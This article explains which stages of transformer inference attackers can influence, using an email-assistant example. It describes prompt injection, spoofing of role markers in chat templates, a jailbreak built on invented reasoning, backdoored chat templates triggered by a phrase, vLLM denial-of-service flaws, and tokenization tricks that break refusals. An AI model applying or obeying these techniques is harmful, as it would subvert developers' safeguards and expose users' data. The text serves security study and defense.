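# Which Parts of Transformer Inference an Attacker Can Influence

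## The steps of inference and who can reach them

A large language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the program again. Inference means running a trained model this way. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for such models in *Speech and Language Processing*. Most chat models in common use are "decoder-only" transformers, which work from left to right and base each new piece of text on the text before it.

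Many people besides the user can affect or observe a run of a transformer model, including someone who writes a web page the model later reads, another customer whose requests run on the same machine, and whoever packaged the model's files. How much any of them can do depends on which step of the computation they can reach.

An office manager, for example, gets an email from a stranger who wants to move a delivery from Thursday to Friday. She clicks a button, and her email assistant writes a two-line summary. The assistant's developer rents a language model from a cloud provider.

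### From the email to vectors

The assistant's code first gathers the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the manager's request for a summary, and the stranger's email. A small program called the chat template then joins them into a single sequence, adding special tokens called role markers that label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Depending on how the developer wrote the assistant, the email is placed in the user's stretch or a tool's. Either way, the model has no separate channel for distinguishing instructions from material to summarize.

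A tokenizer splits the sequence into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "delivery" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four. All later steps work on these numbers. The model's context is the set of tokens it can attend to when it produces the next one. In this case, the context contains text by three authors, including one the manager has never met.

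The model then uses each token's number to look up one row of a large table. This row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that typically has a few thousand entries. Training has adjusted the embeddings so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. If $E$ is the table and $t_i$ is the number of the token at position $i$, the embedding is $x_i = E[t_i]$. At this point, "Thursday" has the same embedding in the stranger's email as in any other text.

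### Through the layers

From here on every position has a vector of its own, which travels up through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Engineers call its path the residual stream. A layer leaves the vector in place and adds a correction to it, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an engineering college in Indiana, illustrate. In the usual arrangement one layer of the stack computes

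$$h_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{norm}(x_1), \dots, \mathrm{norm}(x_i))$$

$$x_i' = h_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

where *norm* rescales a vector so that its values stay in a steady range. Because the layers add, whatever an early layer wrote into a position stays available to later ones, unless one of them happens to cancel it.

The attention layer moves information between positions. For each position it computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, by comparing vectors derived from the two, and then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream. When the model is about to produce the first word of the summary, the last position in the sequence can in this way pick up "Thursday" and "Friday" from the email and "summarize" from the manager's request. Course slides from Stanford describe attention as the only way to move information across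 tokens. If that is right, the stranger's words can affect the summary only through attention. They also can't affect everything. Positions draw on earlier positions and never on later ones, so the email leaves the vectors of the developer's instructions, which stand before it, unchanged. It can only compete with those instructions for weight at the positions that follow both. (Not every current model is a pure transformer. Nemotron-3-Nano, one of four models that Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested, mixes attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary from token to token. There the stranger's text has a further route.)

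The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on keeping model servers running when processors fail, states that attention lets the tokens of a request interact, while feed-forward layers process each token independently. At the position of "Friday", the feed-forward layer can therefore use information from the rest of the email only if attention has already brought it there, so the stranger still influences the layer, but indirectly.

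After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position and compares it with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. That gives one raw score per token, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens were possible for the first word of the summary, "The", "A" and "Delivery", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 70%, 26% and 3.5%. Adding 3 to the logit of "Delivery" raises its probability to 42%. Any influence on what the model writes must either change these scores or interfere with how the software chooses a token from them. The software takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which settings such as temperature can change.

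In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk drawn from NVIDIA's work on deployed systems, Harang (2024) describes the loop that most bare model interfaces run. The interface computes the distribution, samples a token, appends it to the input, and checks whether a stopping condition holds. If it does, the interface returns the text; otherwise, it repeats the steps. Harang stresses that a sampled token is "locked in". The model can write a correction later, but the token stays in the text, and the input used to compute the next token includes it. Anyone who influences the opening of the summary therefore has some influence on the rest.

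### Prompt processing and decoding

In the first round of this loop, called prompt processing, the model processes all the input tokens at once and produces the first token of the reply. The later rounds, called decoding, produce the remaining tokens one at a time. Xu and colleagues explain that each of these rounds needs new computation only for the newest token, because the server keeps the attention keys and values of the earlier tokens in a key-value cache.

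The phases strain different parts of the hardware. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cloud serving, reports that prompt processing saturates the arithmetic units. Decoding is limited by memory traffic, since the server must reload all the weights and the stored attention history (the cache) for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to sequence length and the number of requests run together, and a long conversation or document can occupy tens of gigabytes of scarce accelerator memory.

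The distinction between prefill and decoding matters to an attacker because each phase leaves its own traces and adds its own load. A very long email delays the first word of the summary. A very long summary prolongs decoding, and the cache grows at every step. Operators track the time to the first token and the time between tokens, and anyone who can time the replies can try to measure them too.

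### Hosted and local models

Where the model runs affects who controls the steps, but not the steps themselves. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as a service and divided such a service into five layers: the supply of the model, the inference runtime, the interface that checks keys and bills for usage, the assembly of the context, and the output. With an ordinary public API (the interface through which programs send requests), the provider controls the first three layers. The developer of the email assistant assembles the context, and the manager contributes one sentence to it. If the developer buys access through a reseller, the reseller also handles the text, and the developer can't easily check which model produced the answer.

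Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the manager could run a similar assistant on her own laptop. Ibrahim and colleagues follow a prompt through such a setup, where an application such as LM Studio or Ollama accepts the text and an engine such as llama.cpp does the inference. The software copies the prompt while parsing it, rewrites it with the chat template, holds it in memory and may save it to disk. When a model runs locally, we know where the computation happens, but we know much less about who can get at the text. Even the server may not be private. On 4 July 2026 the same researchers counted 32,723 Ollama endpoints publicly reachable over the internet.

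Open weights also change what an attacker can know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system including its weights, from black-box attackers, who know very little of it. If the stranger learns that the assistant runs a published model, he can download the same weights and test attacks on his own copy. He can also alter that copy, but this doesn't change the manager's assistant.

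That also holds for hosted models, because the weights normally don't change during inference, so the email doesn't alter the model that handles the next customer's request. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) notes that operators need an expensive retraining run to change what training has fixed, but on the serving side they can use rate limits, content filters and blocklists, which work much the same with any model. An attacker also has a harder time changing what training has fixed than influencing the serving side. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark for models connected to external tools, explicitly assumes that the attacker can't modify the weights or the fixed system instruction.

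Most attackers can influence only the context, the request settings, the shared infrastructure, or the files from which the server loads the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on their own data. Vassilev and colleagues class this as control over the model, but fine-tuning is training and happens before the request arrives. Someone who has broken into the server can also overwrite the weights in memory.

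### Seven attacker positions

The *user* types the request and reads the answer. In the example, the user is the office manager, and she is the person to protect. But anyone with an account can be a user, and a user who wants forbidden output is an attacker. Users write their own part of the context and can try again as often as the rate limits allow.

The *content author* only writes material that the model later reads. This is the stranger's position, and it is the easiest to reach because an email address is enough. The stranger doesn't normally see the system prompt or the summary, chooses no settings, and can't know whether the manager will ever press the button.

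The *API caller* sends requests to the model and sets their parameters. In this example, the caller is the assistant's developer, whose code sets the temperature and the maximum length of the summary. It could also be a thief with the developer's access key, or anyone who opens an account with the same provider to study the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some interfaces give more access than others, by letting the caller raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens or by returning probabilities along with the text. The manager, like most chat users, has none of this access.

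The *co-tenant* is another customer of the provider, whose requests run on the same servers as the manager's. He has no permission to read the email, but he shares hardware with the manager, perhaps including a cache, and can time his own requests.

The *network observer* sits between the assistant and the provider, for instance as the operator of the office's internet connection. Encryption hides the email and the summary from him, but not the size and timing of the packets.

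The *file supplier* publishes or repackages the weights, tokenizer and chat template that others download to run a model. He finishes his work before the stranger writes anything. To attack a hosted assistant, he has to get his files in among the files the provider uses. He can attack the laptop version if the manager, or whoever set up her laptop, chooses his download.

The *host intruder* has access to the machine or process that runs the model, and with enough privileges he can read the email in memory and alter any step from the template to the chosen token. Ibrahim and colleagues study a weaker local attacker, an ordinary program that runs under the same user account as the model server, as browser extensions and editor plugins do. A dishonest provider has the same access as a host intruder without having to break in. A dishonest reseller can at least read and replace everything it relays.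 Zhou and colleagues count both as adversaries, whereas much of the research assumes the provider is honest.

Moving the model to the laptop eliminates the traffic to the provider, and so the network observer. It also eliminates co-tenants, unless other people use the same server. The file supplier and the host intruder become more of a worry, since a laptop owner rarely checks files or isolates programs the way a large provider can. The stranger's position doesn't change, because his email still enters the context.

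The published taxonomies cut the field in other places. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list attackers by access and knowledge, while Vassilev and colleagues list capabilities. The nearest equivalents are these:

| Position | Zhou and colleagues | Natanzi and Tang | Vassilev and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | query-only user | black-box prompt user | query access |
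| Content author | content injector | external-content adversary | resource control |
| API caller | query-only user, with log-probabilities where offered | adaptive query adversary | query access with control over generation |
| Co-tenant | side-channel observer | none | none |
| Network observer | side-channel observer | none | none |
| File supplier | supply-chain attacker | supply-chain adversary | model control |
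| Host intruder | provider or intermediary | insider or operator | none |

Because the table has gaps, a developer who checked the email assistant against only the last two columns could overlook everyone who learns something by sharing a server or watching a cable. The rows are not ordered from weak to strong. Zhou and colleagues note about their own classes that a side-channel observer sees no content but can observe other customers, which a plain user can't. One person can also hold several positions. The stranger might open his own account with the assistant and test his message there as a user before sending it to the manager.

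### Three kinds of harm

An attacker can change the output, learn something he shouldn't, or waste resources. The corresponding security goals are traditionally called integrity, confidentiality and availability. Natanzi and Tang start from these three and add others, such as safety and accountability.

Changed output would be a summary that leaves out the request to move the delivery or reports a request the stranger never made. Leaked information might be the text of the email, the developer's system prompt, the topic of the summary as guessed from packet sizes, or details of the model. Wasted resources are processor time, memory and money. Zhou and colleagues note that hosted services bill by output tokens, so an attack that makes a model write more raises the bill for whoever pays for the request, in this example the developer.

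One attack can do more than one of these things. If the assistant can also send mail, the changed output may be an instruction to forward the inbox, which leaks the user's mail. Vassilev and colleagues keep a separate category for misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Misuse also changes the output, but in this case the user wants the change.

Research has not covered the three evenly. In the collection of Zhou and colleagues, 44.2% of the studies concern whether the model behaves as it should, while 13.3% concern availability, cost, accountability, or whether customers get the model they pay for. Zhou and colleagues sampled the literature on behavior but tried to collect every study on the neglected topics, so the true imbalance is probably larger.

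### Jailbreak, prompt injection and attack success rate

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the manager might coax the assistant into writing something its training forbids. Prompt injection is text that gains more authority over the model than its source should have, such as a sentence in the stranger's email that makes the assistant do something other than summarize. Researchers call this kind of injection *indirect* because the text arrives through outside content. In *direct* injection, a user overrides the developer's instructions.

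Papers differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who injects a jailbreak to override a system prompt. Identifying the victim usually helps to distinguish the two, because in a jailbreak the user attacks the provider's policy, while an indirect injection harms the user.

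Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks are a security issue. Harang's slides list them under "Still not a security issue", but add "Unless you really squint hard". Natanzi and Tang would say that it depends on what is connected to the model. In a chatbot without tools, a jailbreak produces forbidden text, but in a system that can act, the same jailbreak can become a command to read, write or send. Each view makes sense for the systems it covers. The email assistant fits Harang's view until its developer adds a "reply" function, after which it fits Natanzi and Tang's.

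An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as judged by a stated test. For each scenario, *COPEX* specifies the attacker's capability, the intended violation and the criterion for success. Success may mean an unsafe use of a tool, a disclosure, or the acceptance of manipulated content. *COPEX* also groups its results by point of entry, so that a compromised connection doesn't count as a weakness of the model. Rates with different criteria or entry points aren't comparable.

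How many tries an attacker gets matters as much. Harang observes that with random sampling even an improbable output turns up eventually. If one attempt works with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then at least one of $n$ attempts works with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$ that is about 63%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Still, a 1% success rate is much more useful to a user who can try a hundred times in an afternoon than to a stranger whose email the assistant will summarize once.

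## Chat templates and role markers

The email assistant's code stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. Suppose the list has three entries. The system message is "Write two-line summaries", the user message is "Summarize the new email", and the tool message contains the stranger's text, "Can we move Thursday's delivery to Friday?" The chat template writes them out one after another:

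> *(marker: a system message begins)* Write two-line summaries. *(marker: the message ends)* *(marker: a user message begins)* Summarize the new email. *(marker: the message ends)* *(marker: a tool message begins)* Can we move Thursday's delivery to Friday? *(marker: the message ends)* *(marker: an assistant message begins)*

The sequence ends where the assistant's message begins, and the model continues from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) describes the usual format, in which a message opens with a special token reserved for this purpose, followed by the name of the role as an ordinary word.

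Whoever writes the message list chooses the role of each message. An API caller can insert earlier turns that never took place, and some interfaces also let the caller write the first words of the reply. Someone who supplies only the text between two role markers can do neither.

### Why typed markers must stay text

The model processes a role marker like any other token, and later positions can draw on it heavily or very little. The individual words of a stranger's email aren't each labeled "tool", so the model has to infer from the surrounding sequence who wrote what.

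Edelman and colleagues point out that a model could always identify a text's role by finding the most recent special token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. A two-layer transformer can do this. But in ordinary training conversations, other rules work almost as well. Short requests usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools, so a model that relies on style will rarely make a mistake until someone tries to mislead it.

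The simple rule also assumes that only the template can produce special tokens. This can fail because server software commonly renders the whole conversation as text before tokenizing it. Suppose the stranger types the characters that spell the closing marker, followed by an imitation of a user message. If the tokenizer turns every occurrence of those characters into the special token, the email ends early and the stranger's words become a new user message. The model then receives the same tokens as if the manager had written that message, so no training could teach it to tell the two cases apart. Edelman and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes a database command.

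To prevent a role marker typed in a message from being treated as a real one, the server has to tokenize message text with special-token parsing turned off, so that the typed marker becomes several ordinary tokens. It can also remove or escape the marker's characters before tokenizing. OpenAI described the problem in 2023, and modern templates rely on this separation between message text and real markers.

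### Ranking the roles

Role markers provide protection only if the model gives some roles more weight than others, and developers train models to do this. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, traces the idea to the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hierarchy ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user.

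Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure that narrows down the acceptable replies. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the developer requires two lines and the manager asks for French, the model should write two lines of French. If the stranger asks for ten lines in the email, the model should ignore that request because it conflicts with the developer's limit. But this rule only settles conflicts. If the stranger also asks for a link to their website, a two-line French summary could include it, so the rule alone would allow it. The model also has to recognize that the email is material to summarize and that its sentences aren't instructions.

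Whether text implies an instruction depends on the conversation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an email that is plain information in one context but in another implies a directive to share project details, which the system prompt forbids. The privilege ranking of roles is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of privilege. An email from a manager's boss and an email from a stranger both arrive as tool output, with the same rank.

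Models learn some of the ranking from ordinary data. In recorded conversations, models mostly follow system and user text, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that a model trained on these conversations learns this association even if nobody intended it. Guo and colleagues deliberately trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking, using reinforcement learning. Each task had a high-priority instruction, a blank for a lower-priority message, and a small program that graded the reply. An attacking model filled the blank by trying messages against the current version of GPT-5-Mini, which was then rewarded for replies that passed.

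Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human attackers who adapted their attempts, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed in roughly one case out of eight. Other performance declined only slightly. Scores on science and mathematics held steady, while the model's win rate in comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. All of these figures come from the model's own developer.

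### Role confusion

The hierarchy fails if the model assigns a passage to the wrong role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that this happens often, because models infer who wrote a passage from how it is written. They tested this with role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate the role of the text at one position from its vector at an intermediate layer.

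In real conversations, role and style go together. The model's reasoning has reasoning markers around it and also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on conversations might learn only the style. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so only the markers could account for a difference in the vectors. The researchers left out the markers' own positions and, for each layer, fitted a logistic regression that gives a probability for each role. For a token $t$ with vector $h_t$, they call the probability of the reasoning role CoTness, after "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write before they answer:

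$$\mathrm{CoTness}(t) = P(\mathrm{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

They then applied the probes to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, against 3% for the user's questions and 5% for the answers. When they removed all the markers, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% for the user role.

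In a larger test with 200 conversations and four open-weight models, Ye and colleagues put user messages between tool markers, as happens when an email contains a command. The probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being in the user role, and less than 20% of being in the tool role.

To test whether the confusion affects behavior, the researchers built a jailbreak that adds invented reasoning, in the target model's own style, to a forbidden request. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of such requests, even under standard jailbreaks. With the invented reasoning, success averaged about 60%. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the reasoning in normal prose and kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure reduced it to 26%.

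That jailbreak requires only a user's access. Ye and colleagues tested an attacker who writes content that the agent reads. They wrote 212 frames around one fixed command, which told an agent to upload a file of secrets. Some frames stated that the text came from the user, others imitated the markers of other models, and some gave no hint of a role. The researchers hid the framed command in Wikipedia pages and had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarize a page 1,000 times. They grouped the trials by how strongly the probes assigned the command to the user role. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The command was the same throughout, so its content can't explain the difference. The probe's score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each frame claimed.

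The probes show that text written in the style of a role leaves a trace in the model similar to that of text placed between the role's markers, and that this trace predicts how likely an attack is to work before the model writes anything. They don't prove that the trace causes the outcome. Rewriting the invented reasoning changed its style, its CoTness and its success together, so style is very probably a cause, but it might work through something the probes don't measure. Ye and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model. Their probes learned to separate the roles on identical text, which would be impossible if markers left no trace. Markers do leave a weaker trace than style, at least in the four models they probed. All 1,000 agent trials used one of the smallest of those models.

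Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, came closer to a causal test by editing vectors inside Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They estimated the direction that separates commands the user wants carried out from commands that are only data, then swapped just that component between two runs that called for different tools. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it changed 82% to 98% of the choices at layers 18 to 22, where swapping everything except that component changed 4% to 7%. A probe could read the role at layers before those where the edits had much effect. So this kind of signal can steer behavior, but reading it accurately at one layer doesn't show that the model uses it there. The edits that reduced real injections transferred poorly from one source of outside text to another.

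### Imitation markers and detectors

Edelman and colleagues tested newer commercial models with injections that combined text that sounds like a user and typed imitations of the role markers, which the tokenizer had correctly left as ordinary text. They used AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents work with simulated email, files and calendars. Since a model may refuse a harmful task whoever requests it, they compared how often it carried out the task when the request came from a real user and when it came from the injection.

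| Model | Task from the user | Task from the injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, the injection had nearly the same authority as the user. In a second test with harmless tasks, more than 95% of the injections worked on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 72.5% worked. The researchers let the attacker insert any text unescaped, and a tool that strips marker-like strings would make the attack harder.

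Models differ in which cue misleads them. Style alone almost never misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to style. Training a model to resist one kind of cue doesn't reliably help it resist the other. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style, it became slightly better at resisting a few imitation markers, but not those in Qwen's own format. Training it to resist imitation markers didn't help against style at all.

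A detector can avoid some of this difficulty because the server builds the sequence and can record the true role of every token. The detector can compare that role with a probe's reading and raise an alarm when part of a tool message registers as user text. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI adapted the probes of Ye and colleagues to two other models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing. On the two models, it was 0.82 and 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.63 and 0.76 for unsuccessful ones. They measured resemblance to system text instead of user text, so this wasn't a strict replication. A method that tracks how far attention shifts away from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks, with 0.95 and 0.89.

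Edelman and colleagues found that the original probes were inconsistent as detectors, so they trained their own on whole conversations made of random tokens. The new probes separated clean inputs from injections almost perfectly in their tests and added little computation. But they only detect text that imitates a role, and they need access to the model's internal vectors, which a provider has but a developer who rents the model doesn't.

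### The template as a program

So far the template has been honest. But it is itself a program, usually written in a templating language called Jinja2, with loops and conditions, and it runs on every request. Many people who run models on their own machines download them as GGUF files, a format that packs the compressed weights, the tokenizer and the template into a single file. Volunteers often produce these files from a developer's original release. A file supplier can therefore replace the template and leave the weights alone. (An altered tokenizer file is a separate danger.)

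Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied this attack. If $T$ is the original template and $m$ the list of messages, the altered template $T'$ produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \text{hidden instruction} + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains a trigger phrase} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The modified template puts the hidden instruction at the start of the system text, where models are most likely to follow it. The trigger can be a common phrase that users type on their own, such as a polite request for precision. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

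The researchers asked eighteen models from seven families 500 factual questions, using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. When the altered template was used with the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. In the other conditions, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, which they count as no measurable degradation. Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same prompt as the original, so the laptop's owner could use the model for months without noticing anything. The effect varied considerably between models, with Llama-3.1-70B getting almost every triggered question wrong and Qwen3-4B still answering 68% correctly.

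Three of the models also ran on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). As expected, since each engine runs the same template first, the attack's success differed by less than 5% on average. In AgentDojo, altered templates made two models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered cases, and a defense that marks off untrusted text made no difference.

An input filter can't detect the hidden instruction because it checks only what the manager typed and what the stranger wrote, and the template adds the instruction afterwards. A filter that checks the finished sequence could detect it, but would need to distinguish it from the system text the developer intended. Engines now run templates in a sandbox to stop them from executing arbitrary code on the machine, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the altered template only writes text, as templates normally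 do.

The most dependable check is to extract the template from the file and compare its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, with the hash of the original developer's version. Any alteration changes the hash, and a line-by-line comparison then shows where. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. Checking one download takes almost no effort, but it requires a trustworthy original. The check also flags every harmless change, such as the instructions companies often add to templates, so someone checking many files has to review many of these.

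Automated review can look for templates that loop over the messages, test for a particular phrase in the user's text, and insert something into the system text. An attacker who expects such a scan can encode the phrase or spread the logic over several blocks. GGUF files currently circulate without signatures. A signature would show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but a dishonest publisher could still sign a malicious template.

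Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and its security scans raised no warning. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that it didn't consider the behavior a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio said that users are responsible for the models they choose to trust.

### Templates that arrive with a request

Some servers let API callers supply a template, which is a program that the server runs. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, had one request field for a template and another for extra template arguments. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-61620. A template with deeply nested loops can use up the processor or memory until the server stops answering other customers. Blocking the template field didn't prevent this,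 because the server merged in the extra arguments afterwards, and a template among them overwrote the approved one. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0.

An attacker can exploit CVE-2025-62426 without a malicious template. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026), vLLM passed on callers' extra arguments without checking them, so a caller could turn on an option that made the server tokenize the text while applying the template. This blocks the loop that handles incoming requests, so a long enough input makes everyone else wait. Versions from 0.5.5 were vulnerable until the fix in 0.11.1.

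OSV rates both flaws as medium severity, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. Normally only an API caller can set these fields, but a chat user can too if the developer's code forwards whatever parameters the user's browser sends.

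## Tokenization

The tokenizer turns the template's text into numbers. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which learns its vocabulary from a sample of text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm, which starts from single bytes (an English letter is one byte), finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often, and merges it into a new token. It keeps merging pairs until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, and records the merges in order.

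Suppose the sample consists of "day" five times, "pay" three times and "dad" twice. The pair *a, y* occurs eight times, more than any other, so the first merge creates *ay*. The most frequent pair is now *d, ay*, which occurs five times, so the second merge creates *day*. The third joins *p* and *ay* into *pay*. If training stops there, the vocabulary contains the four letters plus *ay*, *day* and *pay*.

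To encode a new word, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. For "payday" this gives:

| Step | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Start | p, a, y, d, a, y |
| Merge 1 (*ay*) | p, ay, d, ay |
| Merge 2 (*day*) | p, ay, day |
| Merge 3 (*pay*) | pay, day |

The same text always produces the same tokens, and researchers call this standard result the canonical tokenization. But other sequences from the same vocabulary also spell "payday", such as [p, ay, day]. A word of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between characters, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so there are at most

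$$2^{n-1}$$

ways to split it. *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) gives the example of "table", with 16. "Payday" has 32 conceivable splits, of which only nine use tokens in the small vocabulary above.

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of the word "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer always splits into [p, enguin], although [peng, uin] is also valid. The model looks up an embedding for each token, so the two versions enter the first layer as different inputs.

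### Unusual splits and refusals

Models can usually handle text split in nonstandard ways, even though developers train them almost entirely on standard splits. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks using randomly chosen splits. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%. Some unusual splits improved performance. When the researchers grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

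Models are less robust to non-canonical tokenization outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested 27 languages and found average relative losses of about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B.

Unusual token splits disrupt a model's refusals more than its comprehension. Geh and colleagues searched for token splits of harmful requests that made a compliant reply more likely, without changing the text. They scored replies from 0 to 1 by how fully each one answered the request. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.28 for Llama 3, from 0.02 to 0.15 for Gemma 2, and from 0.02 to 0.21 for OLMo 2. Other published jailbreaks scored higher on Gemma and OLMo, but they required changing the text.

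Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses so much text that the model learns to associate a word's meaning with its alternative splits too. Safety training comes later and uses comparatively little data, all of it split the standard way. A model can therefore understand an oddly split request without having learned to refuse it. This explanation fits their results, but the paper doesn't test it directly.

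The attack needs two kinds of access that a chat user doesn't have. The search uses the model's probabilities, which an attacker can get from his own copy of an open-weight model. He then has to submit token numbers instead of text, which only some interfaces accept. Content authors and API callers limited to text can't use this attack. A co-tenant can't influence how text is split into tokens, though tokenization can leave traces in the hardware he shares.

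The same limit complicates research on other attacks. Many methods search for harmful token sequences, some of which change when they are written out as text and tokenized again. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing such attacks, notes that earlier checks missed tokens that merge across boundaries, such as the one between the attacker's text and the template. Correcting these and similar tokenization errors raised measured success by up to 28% on some models, so older figures may understate what an attacker with a text-only interface can do.

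### Fragmented words

A user can't choose token numbers, but she chooses the characters that determine the tokens. BPE tokens normally don't cross spaces, so if someone types "pa yday" instead of "payday", a change that a human reader barely notices, the first merge can no longer join *a* and *y* in "pay". The tokenizer then produces *p*, *a*, *y* and *day*.

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, tested what this does to refusals in five model families, using models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They compared the logits of words that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those that open a compliant reply, such as "Sure". If $R$ and $A$ are these two sets of tokens and $u$ stands for the logits of the first reply token, then

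$$\mathrm{gap} = \max_{r \in R} u_r - \max_{a \in A} u_a$$

A positive gap means the model leans toward refusing. The researchers added spaces one at a time, placing each one where it lowered the gap most. Depending on the model, 80% to 100% of the requests that started with a positive gap ended with a negative one.

A negative gap doesn't determine whether the rest of the reply is harmful. In 167 such cases from four of the models, a judge model rated 18% of the replies fully harmful and 30% partly harmful. The other 52% started differently but contained nothing harmful.

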